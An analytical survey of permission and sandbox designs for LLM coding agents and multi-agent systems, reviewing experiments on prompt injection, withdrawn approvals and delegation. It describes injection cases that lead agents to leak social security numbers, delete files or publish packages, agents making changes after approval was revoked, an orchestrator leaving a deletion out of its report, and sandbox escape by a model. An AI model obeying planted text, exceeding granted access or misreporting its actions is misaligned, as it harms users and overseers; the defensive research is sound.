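The request in step 3 adds handles for reading and writing the file to the options given to the model on its next turn, but doesn't open the file. Each handle is an identifier in PORTICO's own records, not an operating system's handle to an open folder, and is tied to one task, one file, one kind of access and one grant. When the grant closes, the handles stop working. The model may still have the file's path and the old handles, but it can't use them to open the file.

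PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, because a hijacked agent could keep a grant open indefinitely if PORTICO relied on the model to report that a step was finished. A grant can end when tests launched by the monitor have passed, when the workflow software moves to another phase, or when an authenticated person revokes it. If the model writes that it has completed the subgoal, PORTICO logs the claim but changes nothing. Reopening a closed grant also requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval.

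### The condition for using a capability

Before each request, PORTICO works out which capabilities the model can use. In simplified notation, the model can use capability c at turn t if

allowed(c) ∧ phase(c, t) ∧ (initial(c) ∨ live(c, t)),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The first term is true if none of the contract's general prohibitions applies, such as a ban on network access. The second is true if the current phase of the task permits the action. The last part is true if the contract provided the capability from the start, or if an open grant covers this tool, this file and this kind of effect.

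In the example, `live` is true for the serialization file between steps 3 and 5 and false afterwards. Because it was not among the initial files, the whole condition becomes false when the grant closes. The packaging notes always fail at the first term. The model's stated reason for requesting a file is not part of the condition, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on the result.

### What withdrawal changed in the tests

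Santos-Grueiro ran most of the tests with Qwen3-Coder 30B. To isolate the effect of withdrawal, one test compared PORTICO with a system that started with the same files and received the same grants at the same turns, but never closed them. Both systems completed all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the comparison system allowed all ten.

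In a second test, scripts tried to write through old handles in six cases. PORTICO carried out none of the forbidden writes, while the comparison system carried out all six. The results were the same in six more cases where the model received a planted instruction to reuse its handle for a file write, a Git change or a network request.

These results follow almost directly from the design, because an old handle keeps working unless something closes it. They confirm that the code enforces closure, but they can't show how often a real agent would misuse leftover access.

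On 37 small coding tasks with five runs each, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs (87%), compared with 180 (97%) under a fixed allowlist. A version that allowed only the initial files completed 21%, so temporary grants recovered most of the lost completions. Withdrawing access sometimes prevented completion, however. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model setup, while a version that kept every grant open completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or offered no way to reopen it, and sometimes the model didn't ask again. In the main test on real projects, both versions completed all 14 tasks.

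Santos-Grueiro also tested the effect of what the model can see. In one version, the model saw a broad menu of possible actions, but the same rules still decided which ones would run. Over 20 runs, blocked requests rose from 67 to 84, and no forbidden action took place in either version. The proposed explanation is that a model plans around the options it is shown, so showing it unusable ones leads to more requests that the monitor has to refuse.

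All 17 extra refusals came from runs where the agent failed its task. Each version completed only 5 of the 20 runs, so the counts mostly reflect agents that were already stuck. In a separate check on eight other tasks, the difference reversed, with 48 blocked requests under PORTICO and 39 with the broad menu. Hiding unusable options may still be sensible, but these tests don't show that it reduces bad requests.

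### What PORTICO takes for granted

PORTICO's guarantee holds only if the contract is right, every tool call passes through the monitor, and the tool catalogue correctly identifies the files and effects of each call.

The contract is the weakest of these. In the main tests, the contract that PORTICO enforced also defined which actions were forbidden, so a badly written contract could still score zero violations. Santos-Grueiro did test changes to the timeout contract. The agent couldn't finish the task when the contract lacked the rule for the serialization file, and it could read the packaging notes when a mistaken rule allowed them. Eight templates produced contracts for all 70 test tasks, but Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long a contract takes to write or whether two people would write the same one.

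The other two assumptions may not hold for shell commands. PORTICO tries to work out which files and network addresses a command will use. If it can't classify a command, it refuses to run it or asks for approval. But a permitted test command runs the project's own code, which only an operating-system sandbox can confine. A harness that starts a new sandbox for each command could build each sandbox from the grants open at that moment, so closing a grant would also affect the next command.

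Withdrawing access also can't remove what the agent has already read, because the text remains in the transcript. If the file contained a password, the agent still has it. Temporary grants give more protection against later writes and against reading information added to the file after the step ended.

### When approval disappears before the action finishes

PORTICO handles one request at a time. If a grant closes while an action is under way, the monitor must either process the closure before the action takes effect or check the handle again at the last moment. The follow-up, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), examines what happens without that second check.

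Suppose an agent reads an approval, prepares a software release and publishes it a minute later. If the owner withdraws the approval during that minute, a check of the release's version still passes because the release hasn't changed. This is a check-to-use race in which the permission changes instead of the file. Santos-Grueiro found 17 fixed security advisories involving approvals in the agents Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product did. In the other five, the approval still applied after a later change, such as a rewritten script.

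An experiment tested whether agents running on five models would notice such changes themselves. The agents were instructed to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. When the agents weren't notified, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemma and Qwen each made an unauthorised change in 25 to 34 of 36 runs. Claude Fable 5 did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider didn't refuse. The agents had no way to see some of the owner's changes, but even when a fresh read would have revealed one, the first four models each went ahead in 8 to 13 of 14 cases.

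A timely notice reduced the unauthorised changes to one for GPT and none for the two Claude models, but Gemma still made 10 and Qwen 15. Telling the agent helps, but the service that applies the change must also check the approval. Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate performs the check and the change as one indivisible operation, so nothing can happen between them.

Authority is simple to limit to one task and then withdraw when one service controls both the approval and the resource. With two services, the approval service can issue a single-use reservation that expires after a short time. If someone withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation remains usable until it expires. The short lifetime limits this delay, but immediate withdrawal requires the services to coordinate at the moment of the change. A file tool on the user's own machine can avoid the problem if the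 monitor holds a lock while it checks the grant and writes the file.

### CapScope, IntentCap and AgentCap

A person has to write PORTICO's contract. In CapScope, built by Bouras and colleagues, a model does that job. A model also does it in IntentCap (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026, *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*), but only within limits that the user has set. AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026, *AGENTCAP*) uses a policy that a developer writes for a whole application.

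| System | Who writes the grant | What checks it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTICO | A person, in a task contract | The monitor, at every tool call | Until a trusted event ends the step |
| CapScope | A model, from the user's request and the project's file names | The harness, at every tool call | The whole session |
| IntentCap | A model, within what the user selected | A fixed program, before every action | A set number of uses, with an expiry time |
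| AgentCap | A developer, in a policy | A policy engine, and then a gateway to the tools | A set time and number of calls |

CapScope does not change its upper limit on the agents' permissions until the session ends, so it does not address lingering authority. All three test runs in which a planted instruction succeeded involved AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically.

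Bouras and colleagues give two ways this could happen. An agent may have received more access than its subtask needed, such as write access to a folder instead of one file. Or the planted text may have changed how the orchestrator described a subtask, which led it or the harness to choose the permission the attacker wanted. In both cases the upper limit held, but the attacker could influence how permissions were divided below it.

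**IntentCap** addresses a different weakness, in which an agent takes a permitted action on the wrong target. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named GitHub repository. An attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the PDFs to use the attacker's repository instead. An ordinary allowlist would let the request through because both the tool and the website are permitted.

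IntentCap accepts each part of a grant from only one kind of source. The user's request supplies the goal, the chosen files and the destinations. Workflow instructions, such as a skill file, supply the procedure, and a tool's definition supplies the form of the call. Tool results and file contents may supply only data. The model proposes a short-lived grant, called a lease, and a fixed program checks where each part came from. The program refuses the attacker's repository because it isn't in the user's request. A valid lease in this example allows one report and expires after the agent uses it.

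Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing test sets, and IntentCap accepted none of the unsafe ones. When they treated all four kinds of source as one, the checker accepted 94% of the 3,823 events it should have refused. IntentCap's success in these tests clearly depends on keeping the sources separate. But replaying recorded events doesn't show how a live agent would behave, and Zheng and colleagues leave attacks on a complete system and attackers who adapt to it for future work.

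The rule would also be awkward for programming. A user who reports a bug often doesn't know which files cause it, so the agent has to learn their names from the code. Under IntentCap, the user would have to authorise a broader selection in advance, most naturally a project folder. The agent could then choose any file in that folder, and hidden text could influence the choice.

**AgentCap** issues signed tokens, each for one kind of action on one resource. In its banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. To request it, the agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance. The recipient must also appear in trusted material, such as the user's request, and not only in a retrieved document. Every refusal or abnormal result lowers the agent's trust score. By default, the agent loses write access after two of these and all access after three.

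Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two sets of simulated attacks, neither involving coding. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office tools, the share of successful attacks fell from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o and from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell from 23% to 9% with GPT-4o and from 12% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 3 to 12 percentage points.

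Some of the remaining attacks only sought a misleading answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used a tool-call argument that the policy didn't protect or a field that it hadn't marked as untrusted. The researchers ran each condition only once. They froze the policies before running the attacks, which is good practice, but they had read the descriptions of the test tasks before writing them. A developer usually has to write a policy without knowing what users will request.

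### Cloudflare's task templates

In August 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare published Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design for organisations that run many agents. A person writes a template for each kind of task, and every run receives the permissions in its template, except any that the person or service behind the run doesn't have. A template might let an agent read three database tables for ten minutes. Nobody can widen the permissions during the run, so an agent that needs more has to start a new task.

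The design can also remove permissions early. In Silverlock's example, a nightly agent fetches a report from a payment company, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. It is also allowed to contact the payment company's support desk. When the report arrives, the harness removes the agent's access to the payment company and the support desk. It gives the agent the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. The agent later reads a planted instruction in a ledger to attach the account history to a support case, but it can no longer reach the support desk. The summary has a fixed format with no free text, so the agent can't put the account history there either.

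PORTICO withdraws access because the agent has finished with it, while Cloudflare's design does so because the agent is about to see something sensitive. A coding harness could use both, for example by cutting off the network before the agent reads a file of customer records. But Silverlock reports no experiments, and the design is better suited to running a nightly job than to fixing a new bug. It also covers only agents that act under the authority of one person or service. Silverlock considers access for an agent shared by people with different permissions an unsolved problem.

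### Who decides what the task needs?

The main objection to all these systems is that someone must still decide what a task needs. Zhong and colleagues found that policies fixed in advance fit agents badly because those needs vary so much. A person who writes a new contract for every task may spend longer on the contract than on the task. A model can write one quickly, but then the designer has to consider whether anything the model has read could influence what it writes.

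| System | Does a model decide what the task needs? | How injected text could influence the grant |
|---|---|---|
| PORTICO | No, it can only request what the contract lists | By prompting a request for a listed file that suits the attack |
| CapScope | Yes, before any agent reads a file's contents | Through file names, or through the division of permissions between agents |
| IntentCap | Yes, within what the user selected | Through data fields, or through text that the system attributes to the wrong source |
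| AgentCap | No, the model picks a purpose from the developer's list | Through arguments or fields that the policy doesn't protect |
| Cloudflare's design | No, a person approves each template | Through activity records that make a template look too narrow |

In AgentCap, a hijacked model can name a false purpose, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat the stated purpose as evidence of good behaviour. It only stops the agent from using a tool for purposes the developer never listed.

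CapScope's protection depends on the user's request being trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable when a developer types the request at a terminal, but it fails when an automated workflow starts from a bug report or proposed change written by a stranger, because the model then predicts permissions from a request that may contain an attacker's text.

Even when the request is clean, models often choose the wrong permissions for a task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested two models on 100 written tasks from an invented company, with 15 possible permissions such as reading a database or sending external email. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks and left out a necessary one in 11%. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model that Noyan trained to choose permissions, granted too much in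 23% and too little in 21%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave out a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

The same test also gives the best argument for predicting permissions by task. Giving each department a fixed set of permissions, instead of all 15, removed 28% of them, weighted by risk. Adding the small model's predictions raised this to 84%. The 84% overstates the benefit because it includes necessary permissions that the model removed by mistake, but even these unreliable predictions left an attacker much less to use than the fixed sets alone did.

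A quarter of the small model's unnecessary grants involved one permission, reading the database, which covered both harmless and sensitive records. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would help more than improving the model. Read access to a project folder has the same problem when the folder contains both source code and a .env file.

Noyan warns that a poisoned task description will also produce excessive grants, but the experiment included no poisoned descriptions and didn't involve coding. The necessary files may be easier to predict in a small project with clear file names, as in the CapScope test, than in a large project where the cause of a bug is unknown.

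AgentCap was compared with Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy at the start of a task. Agents completed 68% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with Progent and 78% with AgentCap's handwritten policies. Progent often blocked legitimate values for a tool because the model hadn't predicted them when it wrote the policy. The result favours handwritten policies, but the people who wrote them had read the task descriptions.

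Cloudflare's software looks for permissions that many successful runs never used and for refusals that coincided with failed work, then proposes changes to the template. A person has to approve each change, partly because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine. Silverlock would keep such decisions rare so that people still read what they are asked to approve.

Reviewing unused permissions is especially useful because a grant that is too wide causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. Developers soon notice a grant that is too narrow, because the agent stops. If they fix only the failures they see, they will keep widening their grants.

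For the same reason, temporary grants work best inside a root folder the user has already set. If a model predicts that a task needs more access than it does, the agent still can't leave that folder. If it predicts too little, the user can add one file without opening the rest of the disk.

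## What does a sandbox achieve when the orchestrator is hijacked?

A sandbox still stops a hijacked orchestrator from directly accessing files and addresses outside its limits. But the orchestrator can also act through its workers, which have their own tools and permissions, so it can still do whatever it can get them to do, even if it can't open a file itself.

Let K₀ be everything the orchestrator can reach directly, and K₁, …, Kₙ everything that each of its n workers can reach. If the workers obey, a hijacked orchestrator can reach

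K₀ ∪ K₁ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ.

A worker may refuse a suspicious request, but nobody should rely on that. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so a worker tends to assume that the orchestrator's requests are authorised.

### One orchestrator and three workers

Suppose a developer keeps a project in /work and asks an orchestrator to fix the bug described in issue 212 on the project's public issue tracker. The orchestrator directs three workers. A reader fetches issues and saves them in /work/issues. An editor changes the source code in /work/app and runs its tests. A publisher uploads finished packages to a public registry, using settings in /work/release. None of the workers needs the customer reports in /work/customers.

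A stranger has planted an instruction in issue 212. The reader agent repeats it in a summary, and the orchestrator follows it. What the attacker can reach depends on how the developer set up the agents.

If the agents all run under the developer's account without a sandbox, the orchestrator can reach any address on the internet and every file the developer can open, including login keys. With one common root, the operating system confines all the agents to /work, the tracker and the registry, so they can no longer reach the keys or any other project. But each agent can still read the customer reports, change the code and upload a package.

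With separate roots, each worker can open only its own folder and /work/shared, where the workers leave files for one another. A hijacked reader can no longer open the source code. But a hijacked orchestrator can ask the editor to change the code and leave it in the shared folder, then ask the publisher to upload it. Compared with the common root, the orchestrator loses access only to the customer reports, which no worker can open. Separate roots mostly move the attacker's access from the individual workers to the orchestrator.

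In the last arrangement, a program outside the models compares each delegated request with the developer's original task. Let T be everything the task allows. The program gives worker i only Kᵢ ∩ T, the permissions that appear in both. The hijacked orchestrator can then reach

K₀ ∪ (K₁ ∩ T) ∪ (K₂ ∩ T) ∪ (K₃ ∩ T).

The developer asked for a bug fix and not a release, so the program refuses any request to upload a package.

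| Arrangement | What a hijacked reader can reach | What a hijacked orchestrator can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account | Everything the developer can | Everything the developer can |
| One common root | All of /work, the tracker and the registry | All of /work, the tracker and the registry |
| Separate roots with a shared folder | /work/issues, /work/shared and the tracker | All the workers' folders, the tracker and the registry |
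| Separate roots, with requests checked against the task | Issue 212 and /work/shared | Issue 212, the source code and /work/shared |

The common root and the check against the task shrink the orchestrator's set the most. The check works only if the program gets T from the developer. If the program relied on the orchestrator's description of the task, a hijacked orchestrator could describe the upload as part of the fix.

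### What the sandbox guarantees

A sound sandbox guarantees that the programs in it can't open files or contact addresses outside its limits, however the model has been manipulated. The guarantee extends to a group of agents if each has its own sandbox, because a worker can't give the orchestrator access that the worker itself lacks. It doesn't cover trusted programs on the host that act on files the agents write. It also assumes that the agents can't break out of the sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public benchmark of container escapes built from known weaknesses, and Claude Mythos Preview has saturated it.

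As with a single agent, the sandbox can't protect the files inside its limits, so a hijacked orchestrator can ask the editor to remove a security check from the source code. The developer can restore the check from a copy of the project's history that the agents can't alter, but has to notice that it's missing first.

The sandbox also can't detect when an agent misuses a permitted channel. If the developer had asked for a fix and a release, T would include the upload. The attacker's code could then reach everyone who installs the update, even though every agent stayed within its permissions.

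Files can also carry the attack from one agent to another. The reader agent may save false instructions in /work/shared, and the editor agent may open the file an hour later and follow them. Both agents would be using a folder they are allowed to use. Stopping the orchestrator during that hour wouldn't help, because the file would still be there.

### How one planted text reaches several agents

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that passes through a whole group of agents. They built an office assistant with an orchestrator and two workers, one that answered questions from a staff database and one that sent emails. The database worker could read private records only when the user had permission to see them. The attacker lacked that permission but could put text in a public part of the database.

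1. An employee with access to the private records asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in.
2. The database worker finds the planted text while looking up the answer, follows it and retrieves all the employees' social security numbers.
3. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator with a request to send them to an outside address.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to the email worker, which sends them.

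The access control worked as intended, because the employee was entitled to see the records. The attacker used one worker's permission to read and another's permission to send, and the orchestrator connected the two.

The researchers ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models, using three sizes of database. In half the runs, the planted text used knowledge of how the database was organised. The table gives the average number of employee questions per successful theft, with ranges across the three databases.

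| Model used for all the agents | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, no thefts with the others | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

All five models date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. Two other results are likely to stay valid for longer because they concern how the agents work together.

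Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack when it ran all the agents. When it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the workers, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker worker had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose from the orchestrator. With GPT-4.1-mini as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 running the workers, the attack succeeded at most once in 84 questions. Developers who save money by using a cheaper model for the workers may lose much of the protection that a careful orchestrator would give.

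Resistance also depended on what the attacker asked for. In a version without the email worker, the planted text contained a request to put the numbers in the public part of the database. Claude Sonnet 4 complied about once in 78 questions with the smallest database, though far less often with the larger ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to resist requests to email private data, but they didn't test this.

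Adding a worker to check the others may not help if it reads the same text. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for a summary of a web page that contained an instruction to delete a file. One worker fetched the page and deleted the file. A second worker fetched the page to verify the summary and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports, and its answer to the user didn't mention the missing file. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. A program that compared the folder before and after the task would have found the deletion without reading the page.

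### Fixing the plan before reading

In 2025 Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text out of planning. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, explain that CaMeL takes the order of steps from the trusted request, so text an agent retrieves later can't redirect the program. It also attaches permissions to data and checks them when the program calls a tool, so private data can't go where it isn't allowed.

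CaMeL's approach would set the steps in the example before anyone opened the issue: fetch issue 212, change the code, and run the tests. The issue could supply details of the bug but couldn't add an upload step. CapScope later applied a similar idea to permissions.

Like IntentCap's grants, a fixed plan suits bug fixes poorly because the agent often learns what it needs only as it works. The plan would stop the planted instruction from causing a release, but not from causing a harmful change to the source code, because the issue's text still influences what the editor writes.

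### Narrowing authority on delegation

An orchestrator can pass on more authority than a request needs. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a planted request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance agent without marking the task as read-only. The payment service accepts the valid credential and pays, because nothing it receives shows that the user asked only for a summary.

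The remedy is to make authority shrink with each delegation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) expresses this as an intersection of permissions. If a request passes from a user through an orchestrator to a worker, the worker can do only what all three are allowed to do. An attacker who hijacks the worker therefore gains very little authority.

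This offers less protection against a hijacked orchestrator. Permissions intersect along each chain, but the orchestrator starts several chains and can act through all of them. It also has to hold, or be able to hand out, every permission that any of its workers needs. Narrowing the workers' permissions doesn't reduce the orchestrator's total authority unless the user's task limits that total first.

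*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) measured the benefit of narrowing credentials when a worker is hijacked, but didn't simulate a hijacked orchestrator. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a worker with the orchestrator's own credential could take all 8,100 actions possible in the environment. With a credential narrowed to its subtask, it could take 1.5 on average. Both results follow directly from how the researchers set up the simulation. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The useful point is that the smaller number depends on the subtask, so it wouldn't grow if a company added more tools.

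Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a monitor that starts from the user's task. A trusted component outside the models turns the task into a root grant, which lists the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and how many more times an agent may delegate. When an agent with grant p delegates to another, the new grant c must satisfy

L(c) ⊆ L(p), O(c) ⊆ O(p), S(c) ⊆ S(p) and d(c) < d(p),

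where L is the set of data labels, O the operations, S the destinations and d the remaining number of delegations. The new purpose must also fall within the old one. The monitor checks every transfer of data against the agent's grant and refuses it if anyone has revoked that grant or one it came from.

In the first test with live agents, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran 45 workflows that contained planted instructions. Data leaked in 38 of them without the monitor and in 9 with it. With the monitor on, the agents also completed all 45 matching workflows that contained no attack. All 9 leaks happened in code review, where a worker handled details of an undisclosed security flaw and was allowed to post a comment that outsiders could read.

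The researchers prove that no monitor could have stopped those nine leaks if it decides by who is acting, for what purpose, with which kind of data and to which destination, but ignores the content and the amount. If such a monitor allows a harmless comment in a public place, it must also allow a comment that matches on those four criteria but contains a secret, because it can't distinguish the two. Anyone can then read the secret. Preventing this requires inspecting the content. The researchers tried a filter that blocked any message containing the secret. In scripted runs, it stopped every leak but let only 20% of the legitimate tasks finish.

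In the scripted runs, a fixed allowlist of destinations leaked as often as DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard's extra checks helped in ten other cases, which it refused and the allowlist permitted. In five of them, a worker kept going after the user had cancelled the orchestrator's task. In the other five, a worker sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. Workers that continue after the orchestrator's task is cancelled are a problem specific to groups of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls them orphaned instances, and a developer who stops a hijacked orchestrator may leave several running.

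The sandbox's protection depends on the root grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 scripted attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before. They wrote their grants from templates for five known workflows, which is much easier than deciding what access an unfamiliar bug fix needs.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a simpler way to limit workers, giving each one only the tools for its role. Their system had six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 planted texts for each, and measured how often an agent acted outside its role. The table shows the results for two of their four defences alone and for all four together.

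| How the attack worked | Instructions to the agents only | Tools limited by role | Signed messages | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the user's input | 19% | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Through a tool's results | 43% | 34% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Through messages between agents | 31% | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Through the orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 16% | 18% | 3.4% |

Limiting the tools did not change how often one agent misled another by message, but it reduced attacks on the orchestrator's coordination by nearly half. That fits the pattern in the example, since tool limits can restrict what a misled agent does but can't keep it from being misled.

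The result for signed messages is harder to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a hijacked worker can still sign a harmful one. Paul and Nandy also recorded each message's history, and perhaps those records explain most of the result. They tested models from 2024 and reported the highest rate among three models, so the percentages are probably too high for current systems. They also used a fixed set of planted texts, and attackers who adapted to the defences might succeed more often.

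### What common frameworks check

A framework is a ready-made library for building agents, and developers often rely on its default settings. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. Its "capability gates" are lists of the tools an agent may call, so they aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense.

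All the frameworks let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a call is authorised with the values the model has filled in. If an agent may issue refunds, for instance, the framework checks that the account number has the right format, but not whether the money should go to that account. The agent becomes a confused deputy, using a permitted tool for the wrong party.

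Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this in LangChain with a simulated shop. A script supplied a fixed call to redirect the shop's income to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried it out. Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the new account wasn't on a list the shop's operator had approved. A similar demonstration worked in LlamaIndex.

The paper gives no rate for how often a permitted tool served the wrong party. The demonstrations show what happens when a single call goes unchecked, and the audit shows that the check is missing by default. The paper's percentages come from a separate test of 27 models, which measured how often a model attempted an unauthorised call, with the real effects blocked. On average, 12 cheaper models did so in 60% of trials and 15 leading models in 19%. Estimating the rate of actual harm from these figures would require knowing how many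 developers had added their own checks.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 scripted attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could learn from earlier refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test. These are small tests of the author's own software. The approach suits payments better than programming, because an operator can list approved accounts but can hardly list every acceptable line of code.

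Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about frameworks for groups of agents. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation rules. The three frameworks had no built-in way to confine a worker's authority. MCP restricts each access token to one server, which helps against token theft, but it has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another. None of the frameworks is presented as providing this protection, so developers have to add it.

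### Harm from steps that are each allowed

Checking each request separately can miss an attack that two agents carry out together. Suppose an editor agent may read a file of test passwords and write to /work/shared, and a publisher agent may upload any file in that folder. The editor can copy the passwords into a notes file there, and the publisher can upload it, without either agent breaking its own rules.

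Hegelich and colleagues keep track of such combinations by labelling files and agents. A label records how far the system trusts the information's origin and whether it is sensitive. If agent A writes file f and agent B later reads it, the system updates the labels like this:

label(f) ← label(f) ⊔ label(A), and then label(B) ← label(B) ⊔ label(f),

where ⊔ means the more restrictive of the two, for trust and sensitivity separately. In the example, the editor becomes "sensitive" on reading the passwords, the notes file takes the label from the editor, and the publisher takes it from the file. The system then refuses the upload, because an agent with that label may not use the network. The paper also narrows each worker's permissions on delegation, but the labels are what catches the combination.

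The researchers compared three policies on 12 attacks and 12 ordinary programming workflows, each with five steps.

| Policy | Attacks blocked | Ordinary workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each action separately | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Block changes, commands and network use after an agent reads outside text or a sensitive file | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Labels that follow information between agents and files | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

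The middle row shows why the labels need several levels. Most programming tasks begin with outside text, such as a bug report, so an agent that isn't allowed to take any action after reading such text is almost useless.

Only one of the four attacks that the separate checks missed involved two agents. Two others involved harmful files whose contents the policy didn't inspect, and in the fourth a single agent read planted text and ran a permitted program. The evidence that labels stop attacks across agents therefore consists of one scripted sequence and a good argument for why they should. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence themselves, and they tested fixed sequences of tool calls instead of live agents. In a larger test of single calls, their system blocked 124 of 132 attacks at first, and all 132 after they added rules for the kinds it had missed.

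The labels also questionably treat an agent's summary of an outside issue as more trustworthy than the original, which lets agents edit code and run isolated tests based on the summary. In the experiment by Naik and colleagues, a worker's paraphrase passed on the attack and made it harder to recognise. A summary could carry a planted instruction to the editor in the same way. The system would still block the network and arbitrary commands, so the harm would stay inside the project, but the source code would be exposed.

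The system in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also checks each request against what has already happened in the session. On AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that AgentCap's developers used, it reduced the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero. The agents' performance on their tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another, because a rule that stops private data from leaving will sometimes block a message that the user wanted to send. Muruaga both developed the system and tested it.

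Hegelich and colleagues let a person approve such exceptions. In one of their ordinary workflows, the agents could send out release notes only after an explicit step cleared the notes for publication. The researchers scripted that step, so the test doesn't show whether a real developer would have read the notes first. In the issue 212 example, the developer would have to review the editor's change before the publisher could upload it. One careful review per release is reasonable to ask, and it is the only safeguard here that checks whether the new code does what the developer wanted.
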